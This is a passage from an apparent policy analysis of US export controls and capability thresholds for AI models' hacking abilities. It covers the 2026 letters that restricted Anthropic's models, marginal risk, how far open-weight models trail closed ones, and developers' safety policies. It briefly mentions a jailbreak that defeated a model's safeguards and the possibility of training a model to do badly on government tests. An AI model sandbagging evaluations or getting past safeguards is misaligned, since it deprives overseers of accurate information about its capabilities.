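The government has also become less open about its other tests. The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader. Two anonymous former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. De Mooy dates the reported order to stop publishing to June. The centre and AISI released their assessment of Kimi K3 in July, so any order given in June did not take full effect at once.

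### The letters to Anthropic

The Commerce Department can also require a licence without changing any public rule, by sending one company an "is-informed" letter stating that a specific export needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says that the department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The department does not publish the letters, but they often precede a public rule.

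On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The requirement applied wherever that person was and included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic replied that it could not block only foreigners at short notice, and it turned off both models for everyone.

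Press reports traced the letter to a jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that an Amazon researcher found one in Fable 5 and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it. Officials reportedly feared that attackers could use the jailbreak to find unknown flaws and write working exploits.

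Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter. He had decided that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence for the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees. Anthropic described the recipients as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not lift the licence requirement for Fable 5.

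De Mooy counts the shutdown as 19 days, which puts its end at about 1 July. The second letter had not covered Fable 5, so restoring it must have required either another government decision or a way for Anthropic to comply. The terms are unclear from the public accounts.

The government has not published its reasons or either letter, so claims about the episode rest on different kinds of evidence.

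| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Anthropic needed a licence for access by any foreign person | The first letter, as Mayer Brown describes it |
| The government relied on two legal powers | The first letter, as Mayer Brown describes it |
| An Amazon researcher's jailbreak led to the letter | Press reports |
| The jailbreak was minor and worked on other companies' models | Anthropic's statement |
| Anthropic could not block only foreigners in time | Anthropic's statement |
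| Some partners could use Mythos 5 without a licence | The second letter, which Reddie quotes |

### Reasons, objections and legal grounds

The government's case must be inferred from this evidence. Safeguards were supposed to keep ordinary users from accessing Fable 5's full hacking ability. If a jailbreak defeated them, anyone with an account could have used that ability, including a foreign intelligence service. Mayer Brown accepts that these models' reported capabilities gave the worry about foreign military intelligence a factual basis.

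Anthropic objected that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models. It added that the jailbreak also worked on models that had been on sale for months. If so, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have used the same method on a competitor's model, and the shutdown would have mostly hurt legitimate customers.

Anthropic's objection depends on how much better Fable 5 was at hacking than the models an attacker could use instead. A jailbreak that works on ten models is most dangerous on the most capable one. Nobody has published a test that compares the jailbroken models, so outsiders can't settle the disagreement.

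The legal grounds are also uncertain. The first letter cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers it unprecedented to use these grounds for a worldwide requirement that covers every foreign person.

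The letter also treated remote access to a model as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no code or technology. A bill in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests its supporters think BIS lacks that power now. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, has asked a court to cancel the letter, arguing that it exceeds the government's authority.

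ECCN 4E091 would not have solved the remote-access problem, because it controlled the transfer of weights. Anthropic's customers send requests to the company's computers and get answers without ever receiving the weights.

### What a published level offers

In the Export Control Reform Act, Congress called for rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely" but also flexible enough to adapt, as BIS noted in its 2025 framework. A secret test or a letter is easier to adapt than a published number, but it is less transparent and predictable.

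The best argument for publishing a threshold is that companies can plan for their duties. Training a leading model is expensive, and a developer that knows the threshold in advance can decide whether to build one, how to secure it and when to promise it to customers. Encryption exporters have had this certainty about key length for decades. De Mooy thinks a developer should be able to predict before training ends whether the government will review its model.

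A published threshold also lets people notice unequal treatment. Just Security found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic. Some observers suspected a connection with an earlier dispute, because the Department of War had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February. The government may have had a sound technical reason. But if it had stated a threshold, Anthropic could have shown that a competitor's model also crossed it, and officials could have answered with test results.

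The usual objection to publishing a threshold, that companies will design around it, matters more for limits on computation than for limits on capability. A developer can avoid a limit of 10²⁶ operations by stopping at 9.9 × 10²⁵, and its model loses almost no ability. To stay below a threshold for breaking into hardened networks, the developer has to build or release a model that can't break into them, which is the threshold's purpose. It could still train the model to do badly on the particular tests the government uses, but the government could guard against this by keeping the tests secret while publishing the threshold.

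### What secrecy protects

Classification is easiest to justify for the test material. If developers have seen the tasks, a model's high score may come from memory, as OpenAI warned about Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. Secret tasks avoid this problem. The NSA can also use unpatched flaws and attack methods that it doesn't want to reveal, so its tests could be more realistic than any public benchmark.

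The case for keeping the exact level secret is weaker but reasonable. A precise description of what worries the NSA could reveal to foreign governments which attacks American networks can't withstand. Officials can also change a secret level without months of public comment, which is useful when a model solves tests their designers expected to stay difficult all year.

These arguments do not justify keeping everything else secret. De Mooy would keep technical findings classified but publish the capability categories that trigger a review, the standard of evidence, and yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed and the results. The Federation of American Scientists similarly wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, because an organisation can't currently find out whether it would qualify.

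Secrecy also hides mistakes. AISI disclosed that a router setting had made Zero Energy easier than intended, so readers could take that into account. If the NSA's test had a similar fault, the NSA might designate a model that is less capable than it appears, and competitors and outside experts couldn't point out the error. The developer may not learn enough to object either, because the agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate". The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

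The framework is voluntary, so a developer that distrusts the test can refuse to take part. This has been a weaker defence of the framework since 12 June, because developers now know that the Commerce Department can cut off foreign access to their models overnight, and they may prefer to cooperate. On 26 June, a developer, evidently OpenAI, released its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. Mayer Brown quotes the company as calling this a "short-term step" while it worked with officials on a repeatable process.

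### What a letter can do that a threshold cannot

A case-by-case order works best in an emergency that a capability threshold would miss. The reported strength of Fable 5's safeguards changed in June after someone found the jailbreak, but the model's underlying ability stayed the same. Even if the developer had tested the model honestly, rated it correctly and met every condition for release, officials would still have had a reason to act when the safeguards failed.

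The letter took effect immediately, whereas BIS took more than four years after the 2017 Wassenaar changes to finish its rule on intrusion software. If a jailbreak had given anyone with an account a dangerous new ability, waiting for a public rule would have made no sense.

But the government had no precise way to keep certain abilities from dangerous foreign users. Its letter ended up cutting off every customer from two models, including Americans defending their own networks. Customers had no warning and no date for getting the models back, and there was no published test that Anthropic had to pass. The government could have avoided some of this with a standing rule for failed safeguards. Developers would then have known in advance how serious a jailbreak had to be to require action, what they had to disable and what they had to show before restoring access.

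Commerce could also have used the letter as a temporary measure while it wrote a public control, as it has done with chips. Mayer Brown suggests that once officials identify the technical features that concern them, they could list those features in ECCN 0Y521, a holding category for newly controlled items, so that every developer would know which models might be covered. In November, BIS instead replaced the only entry written for model weights with new controls on chips.

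## Whether the danger of a given capability changes, and thresholds that move with it

Anthropic and the Commerce Department disagreed in June 2026 about how much Claude Fable 5 added to what attackers could already get from other models. Under premise 2, the danger of a capability changes with defences and with what other suppliers offer, so the same question applies to every threshold.

### Marginal risk

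Marginal risk is the harm a model adds to what attackers could do without it. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer it to total risk for cyberattacks, because criminals attacked computers long before AI could help them. They would state the increase in absolute terms rather than as a percentage. A 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks, because heart attacks kill many more people.

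Whether a new model exceeds a risk limit depends on the baseline. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack on a hospital is 10 percent if nobody uses AI, 16 percent with the models already on the market, and 17 percent once a new model joins them. The risk with the new model is 7 percentage points higher than without AI and 1 point higher than with the existing models. A limit of 3 points would stop the release under the first baseline and allow it under the second.

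Developers and researchers use both kinds of baseline. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) start from a baseline where attackers make no significant use of AI. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline when it decides which dangers to track. According to Stelling and colleagues, Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify a release on the grounds that it adds little risk relative to competitors. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this mixture of baselines widespread and inconsistent.

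Few developers carefully measure how much risk a model adds, whichever baseline they use. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds little risk if it only repeats what people can already get cheaply, but finds that most evaluations don't systematically compare models with such alternatives. It also warns that a comparison made at release can go out of date, because users can retrain an open-weight model and weaken its safeguards.

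### Whether defences are catching up

A flaw stops being useful to attackers once everyone has installed the fix. AI can speed up the search for flaws, as GPT-6 Cyber did with Firefox. If Mozilla fixes those flaws and users update, an attacker who later gets an equally capable model will find fewer ways into the browser.

Defenders can also use AI to recognise attacks. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, detected 97.25 percent of phishing emails, which trick people into opening harmful links or giving up passwords, without flagging any legitimate ones. The same study found that AI could write phishing emails about as well as human experts. This ability had therefore become more dangerous to people with ordinary email filters, but possibly less dangerous to people with the best ones.

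The main difficulty is getting defences into use. The Record reports that Britain's NCSC has warned of a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers long-hidden flaws. Attackers can also learn from each published fix where the flaw was, so an organisation that updates slowly may be worse off than before. In December 2026 the NCSC advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", as Infosecurity Magazine reported, and to take offline any old systems they can't patch or monitor. This advice doesn't show how quickly organisations actually install fixes.

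Faster patching would not have prevented the attacks that the NCSC described in November. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes the NCSC's finding that automated attackers had used no new weaknesses and no tools beyond a typical attacker's reach. Their attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper, using software that directs AI agents together with "cheap, capable open models" or access bought from illegal resellers. *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* (UA.News, relaying TechCrunch) adds that the agents often tried lists of weak passwords on systems exposed to the internet. Most of the weaknesses came from years of neglected maintenance, and often no patch was available.

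These attacks needed much less ability than OpenAI's Critical level describes. A model that guesses passwords is dangerous when an attacker can run it against thousands of organisations for almost nothing. That modest ability therefore became more dangerous as it became cheaper to use, even though the weaknesses it exploited were old.

Defenders may also automate more slowly than attackers. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* quotes the NCSC's Dave Chismon, who expects automated defence to struggle to keep up unless organisations approach it differently. A company's staff have to establish that an automated change is safe before they allow it, since it could break the payroll system, for example. Attackers can skip this check because they don't mind if an AI agent breaks the company's systems.

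Premise 2 is therefore right that danger changes, but whether it rises or falls depends on the capability and the victim. Finding flaws in a browser that updates itself should become less dangerous over time, while guessing passwords at a neglected council or clinic may become more dangerous. A threshold raised every year on the assumption that defences improve would be wrong for the council or clinic.

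### How far open-weight models trail

The other half of premise 2 concerns what attackers can get elsewhere. Open-weight models matter most here, because nobody can withdraw one after its release or ban a user who runs it on a private computer.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models with earlier closed models. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, then ran the models on its cyber ranges.

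| Open-weight model | Closest closed model on short tasks | Result on "The Last Ones" range |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, nearly 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

AISI summarised the gap as 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The 4 to 7 month estimate is for the best open model on each test. DeepSeek V4-Pro was more than 7 months behind on the cyber range, because it did worse than a 7-month-old model that was not among the best at hacking.

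Other estimates are similar. Figueiredo (2026), in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, reports that AISI's Andrew Strait put the gap at five to seven months in June. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives four to eight months for AI capability in general, based on outside data.

Open models can stay a steady number of months behind closed models and still be much less capable. Both open models in AISI's study matched closed models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made unusually large advances. AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon open models would repeat those advances. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* describes the first evidence since then. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models. Even so, its safeguards did not stop it from helping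 to write exploits.

GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are cheaper to run, however. At the developers' advertised rates, a range run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Claude Opus 4.5. The extra attempts don't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step, but they help a great deal with simple attacks on many targets.

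### A February model and its downloadable equivalent

Suppose a closed model reached a threshold in February 2026, and its developer gave access only to vetted defenders. AISI's results suggest that anyone could have downloaded a model with similar skill at short tasks by June. A downloadable model with similar skill at whole attacks on a network would follow in September if the lag were seven months, or in December if it were the longest lag AISI measured in 2025.

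The estimate assumes that:

- an open-weight developer reaches the same level and publishes the model
- similar scores on AISI's tests mean similar usefulness to an attacker
- attackers don't get the restricted model sooner through theft, jailbreaks or resellers
- vetted defenders receive it in February and start work at once.

The restriction gives defenders time, and how much that helps depends on how quickly they fix the weaknesses the model can exploit. The last two columns show the share of those weaknesses still unfixed when the equivalent arrives, for two invented repair rates.

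| Lag | Equivalent arrives | Half fixed every 2 months | Half fixed every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | June | 25% | 79% |
| 7 months | September | 9% | 67% |
| 10 months | December | 3% | 56% |

Even a four-month restriction would prevent most of the harm at the faster rate, while a ten-month restriction would leave more than half the weaknesses in place at the slower one. Both rates could easily apply in the same year to different victims, such as users of a browser that updates itself and a hospital with old equipment.

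Once an equivalent open model is available, continuing to restrict the February model achieves much less, because a capable criminal would switch to the open one and probably pay less. The restriction might still stop people who can use a website but can't set up their own model, and it would matter more if the open model were weaker at long attacks, as GLM-5.2 was.

Restricting the February model could also lengthen the lag. Open-weight developers sometimes train their models on the answers of closed ones, and they can't do this as easily with a model that only vetted customers may use. The example leaves out this effect, so it may understate what the restriction achieves.

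### Scheduled revision

Officials could raise a threshold at regular intervals to keep up with the market. The United States tried this with computers, whose speed it measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters needed a licence to sell computers above a set speed to military buyers in about 50 countries, including China and Russia. The last column shows what the 1995 threshold would have become if it had doubled every 18 months, roughly the pace at which computer hardware improved.

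| Announced | Level in MTOPS | Doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 11,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 14,800 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 18,700 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 22,600 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 35,900 |

(A separate limit on the control list rose from 6,500 to 28,000 in 2002.)

The US export-control threshold for computers stayed the same for almost four years and fell well behind processor speeds, which were doubling about every 18 months. In 1999 the Clinton administration promised to review the threshold every six months, and officials then raised it so quickly that it overtook that trend. They were responding to what customers could already buy or build. Ordinary business servers were getting faster by combining several processors, and foreign buyers could link many small, uncontrolled computers to do the work of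 a large one. A threshold based on processor speed would have been far too low by 2002. In 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced its performance measure, millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), with a new one.

Revising the limit therefore kept it usable for exporters, though the first revisions came late. Each increase came mostly because the previous limit no longer kept computers from anyone, and didn't show that faster computers had become safe to sell.

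In the February example, if an equivalent arrived in June, a review every January and July would catch it within a month. If it arrived in September, the old threshold would restrict defenders for another four months. Congress also required the administration to wait 180 days before an increase in the computer limits took effect, though the wait was later cut to 60 days. With a 180-day wait, a change proposed in July would take effect in January 2027, seven months after an equivalent arrived in June.

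Officials would also have to decide on the new level. They could replace 85,000 with 190,000, but "reasonably hardened targets" has no obvious next level, so they would have to write a new description and build new tests, which can take months.

### Thresholds tied to rivals

A developer can avoid waiting for a review by tying its rules directly to what competitors do. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it adjust the safeguards it requires of its own models if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

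The capability threshold stays fixed, and only the consequence of crossing it becomes relative to rivals' safeguards. The third condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it's a weak limit when the rival has published an open-weight model. AISI found that its evaluations of recent open models were "largely unimpeded by safeguards", so almost any working safeguard would be more protective. That leaves the first condition as the main limit, and OpenAI itself judges whether it is met.

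OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February and treated it as High as a precaution. In June, GLM-5.2 matched it on AISI's short tasks, and OpenAI could have argued that a High model without safeguards was now available. But because OpenAI's own rating was precautionary, matching GPT-5.3-Codex did not prove that GLM-5.2 was High, and GLM-5.2's weaker results on the ranges gave further reason for doubt. OpenAI reports that it strengthened its safeguards with each launch after February, so there is no sign that it used the clause to weaken them.

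Another part of the framework lets rivals' models influence decisions under fewer conditions. Whenever OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce how much this affected the judgment.

Anthropic changed a more basic commitment on 24 February 2026, when it replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) with version 3.0. The 2025 policy described a public promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the old policy set capability levels and the safeguards each required, and included a commitment to pause. In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing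 development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause was that a pause by one developer might not make anyone safer. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's argument that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, while responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic instead promised to publish regular roadmaps and risk reports. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the person who led the change, adds that earlier versions of the policy had always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The author accepts that Anthropic had nevertheless let people believe it would pause alone.

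thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that the company had largely given up firm barriers to release and would now rely on arguments it found reasonable. He still preferred an open change to a broken promise. The criticism is fair about predictability. Under the old wording, an outsider needed to know whether the safeguards were adequate. Under the new one, an outsider also needs to know how far ahead Anthropic is and how large a lead counts as significant.

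In the February example, that lead would have been hard to find. AISI's comparison grouped Claude Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a competitor's model released the same month, as the most capable at hacking. If only cyber ability counted, a duty to pause that depended on a significant lead would have lapsed on the day of release, four months before anyone could download an equivalent model. That is much too early if GPT-5.3-Codex had good safeguards, because attackers get less help from a well-protected model than from an unprotected one.

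### Harm-based thresholds

A threshold could change with the estimated harm instead of with what competitors do. Jackson and colleagues propose doing this with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables, each with a set of possible states and a probability for each state. Researchers choose the variables that affect a kind of attack, draw arrows from causes to effects, and fill in the probabilities from model tests, incident data and experts' estimates. When one probability changes, a program recalculates the others that depend on it.

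Jackson and colleagues use phishing as their worked example. In their network, variables such as the AI's writing skill and the quality of the email filter determine the chance that an employee opens a malicious email. They present the network as an illustration and don't supply validated probabilities, but a smaller version shows how it would work.

Let q be the share of phishing messages that are as good as an expert's, and f the share that get past the filter. Jackson and colleagues cite experiments in which 54 percent of people clicked on links in AI-written targeted messages and 12 percent clicked on ordinary ones. The chance that a phishing message succeeds is then:

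P = f × [0.54q + 0.12(1 − q)]

The values of q below and the 20 percent for an ordinary filter are invented. The 2.75 percent is the share of messages that Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed.

| Situation | q | f | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few attackers use AI | 20% | 20% | 4.1% |
| Most attackers use AI | 80% | 20% | 9.1% |
| Defenders use an AI filter | 80% | 2.75% | 1.3% |

Suppose the highest acceptable value of P is 5 percent. With the ordinary filter, P exceeds that limit once about 31 percent of attackers' messages are expert-level. With the AI filter, P stays below 1.5 percent even if all of them are. So c*, the capability that corresponds to the harm limit, changes even though the limit stays the same, as expected from premise 2.

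Such an estimate is fragile because it combines results from different experiments and assumes that a filter catches expert messages as often as ordinary ones. Attackers would also rewrite their messages until more got through. If f rose from 2.75 to 11 percent, P would return to 5 percent, and nobody would know until someone measured the filter again.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a full network needs constant maintenance, that data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, and that security companies may exaggerate threats to sell products. Barrett and colleagues come closer to real estimates by modelling cases such as ransomware attacks on small businesses. Jackson and colleagues note that these models treat each step of an attack as either a success or a failure, with no partial success. Calculation also cannot settle how much harm is acceptable.

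In the February example, a network would need updating in June, when the open model appeared. Total risk would rise because more attackers had the capability, but the marginal risk of giving everyone the February model would fall because many attackers could already use something similar. A developer with a limit on marginal risk could relax its restrictions, while a government with a limit on total risk would have reason to act. Because the same network would support opposite decisions, whoever sets a harm-based threshold has to specify whether it limits total or marginal risk.

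### A fixed threshold with a changing consequence

The threshold can also stay fixed while the consequence of crossing it changes. American officials did this with the 56-bit encryption threshold, and OpenAI did something similar under pressure when Astra reached Critical.

For the February model, a developer could publish the stages in advance. Only vetted defenders would have access until somebody confirmed that an equivalent open model existed. After that, any customer with a verified identity could use the model, and the developer would keep monitoring for attacks. Customers and officials could still see from the label what the model can do, and AISI could use the same description to compare it with later models.

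Such a rule would adapt as quickly as one tied to rivals if someone tested open models promptly. It could also move in both directions. If hospitals took longer than expected to fix their systems, the developer could keep the restrictions longer without claiming that the model had become more capable.

The weakness is that a developer could keep relaxing the restrictions a threshold triggers until the threshold means nothing. It has a commercial interest in doing so, just as it does in a low rating. Publishing the conditions for relaxing restrictions beforehand would help, and so would asking an outside body such as AISI to confirm that an equivalent exists. This need not cause a long delay, since AISI's comparison appeared within about a month of GLM-5.2's release.

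### When each release excuses the next

An especially serious flaw of moving thresholds is that every release can pass while the total danger keeps growing, if each developer compares its new model with those already available. In the hospital example, each new model adds 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of an attack, which is within a limit of 3 points. After ten more models, the chance has risen from 17 to 27 percent.

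*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* objects most strongly to such comparisons for open-weight models, where a developer might justify each release by comparing it with its own last one. An open-weight release also sets the baseline permanently, because nobody can recall the model. Koessler and colleagues add that if companies include the models they expect from competitors in the baseline, each may act recklessly because it expects the others to.

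Developers can correctly reply that refusing the tenth model would not undo the harm from the first nine, which is why marginal risk is useful for judging what one more restriction would achieve. But all ten developers can use the same argument, so it can't limit what they do collectively.

A fixed baseline would expose the growth. If every developer compared the risk with a world without AI, a risk of 16 percent would already exceed the 3-point limit before the next model appeared. But the next developer would then have to stop because of risk its competitors had created, while their models stayed on sale.

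Another possibility is to limit total risk and divide it up. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a risk budget, which treats risk as expected harm and sets an acceptable contribution for each component of an AI system. To apply this to a whole industry, somebody would have to assign each developer a share and enforce it. They would also need much better estimates of total risk than the phishing example can provide. Until those exist, a simpler safeguard is to publish the increase in risk relative to a fixed date alongside the increase relative to the current market, so that readers can see how much a series of small increases adds up to.

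### When only defenders are left waiting

Fixed thresholds have the opposite flaw, because they can keep restricting defenders after attackers have the capability. From June, a criminal could download GLM-5.2, while a security company might still be waiting for approval to use the February model. Only the company would follow the rules, so after that date most of the burden would fall on the people the threshold was meant to protect.

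The November attacks make this objection more pressing. Attackers were already using cheap open models to find old weaknesses very quickly, and the organisations they attacked needed help finding them first. American exporters made a similar complaint about encryption in the 1990s, saying that foreign buyers could get strong products elsewhere.

However, defenders can download the open model too. If it is equivalent to the closed one, defenders lose little when they are refused the closed model, and attackers gain little from getting it. If defenders would lose a lot, the closed model must still be much better, so restricting it still keeps something from attackers. The objection is strongest where attackers can use the open model more easily than defenders can. For example, a hospital may lack the staff to run its own model, or may need a supplier that takes responsibility for mistakes,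 while a criminal needs no such staff or supplier.

Vetted access solves part of this problem if approval is quick and open to small organisations. OpenAI and the US government have both favoured operators of critical infrastructure, but the weaknesses exploited in the November attacks could exist at any organisation with a forgotten server or a weak password. A developer could scan such organisations' systems itself and send them a list of what to fix, without giving them the model's full hacking ability.
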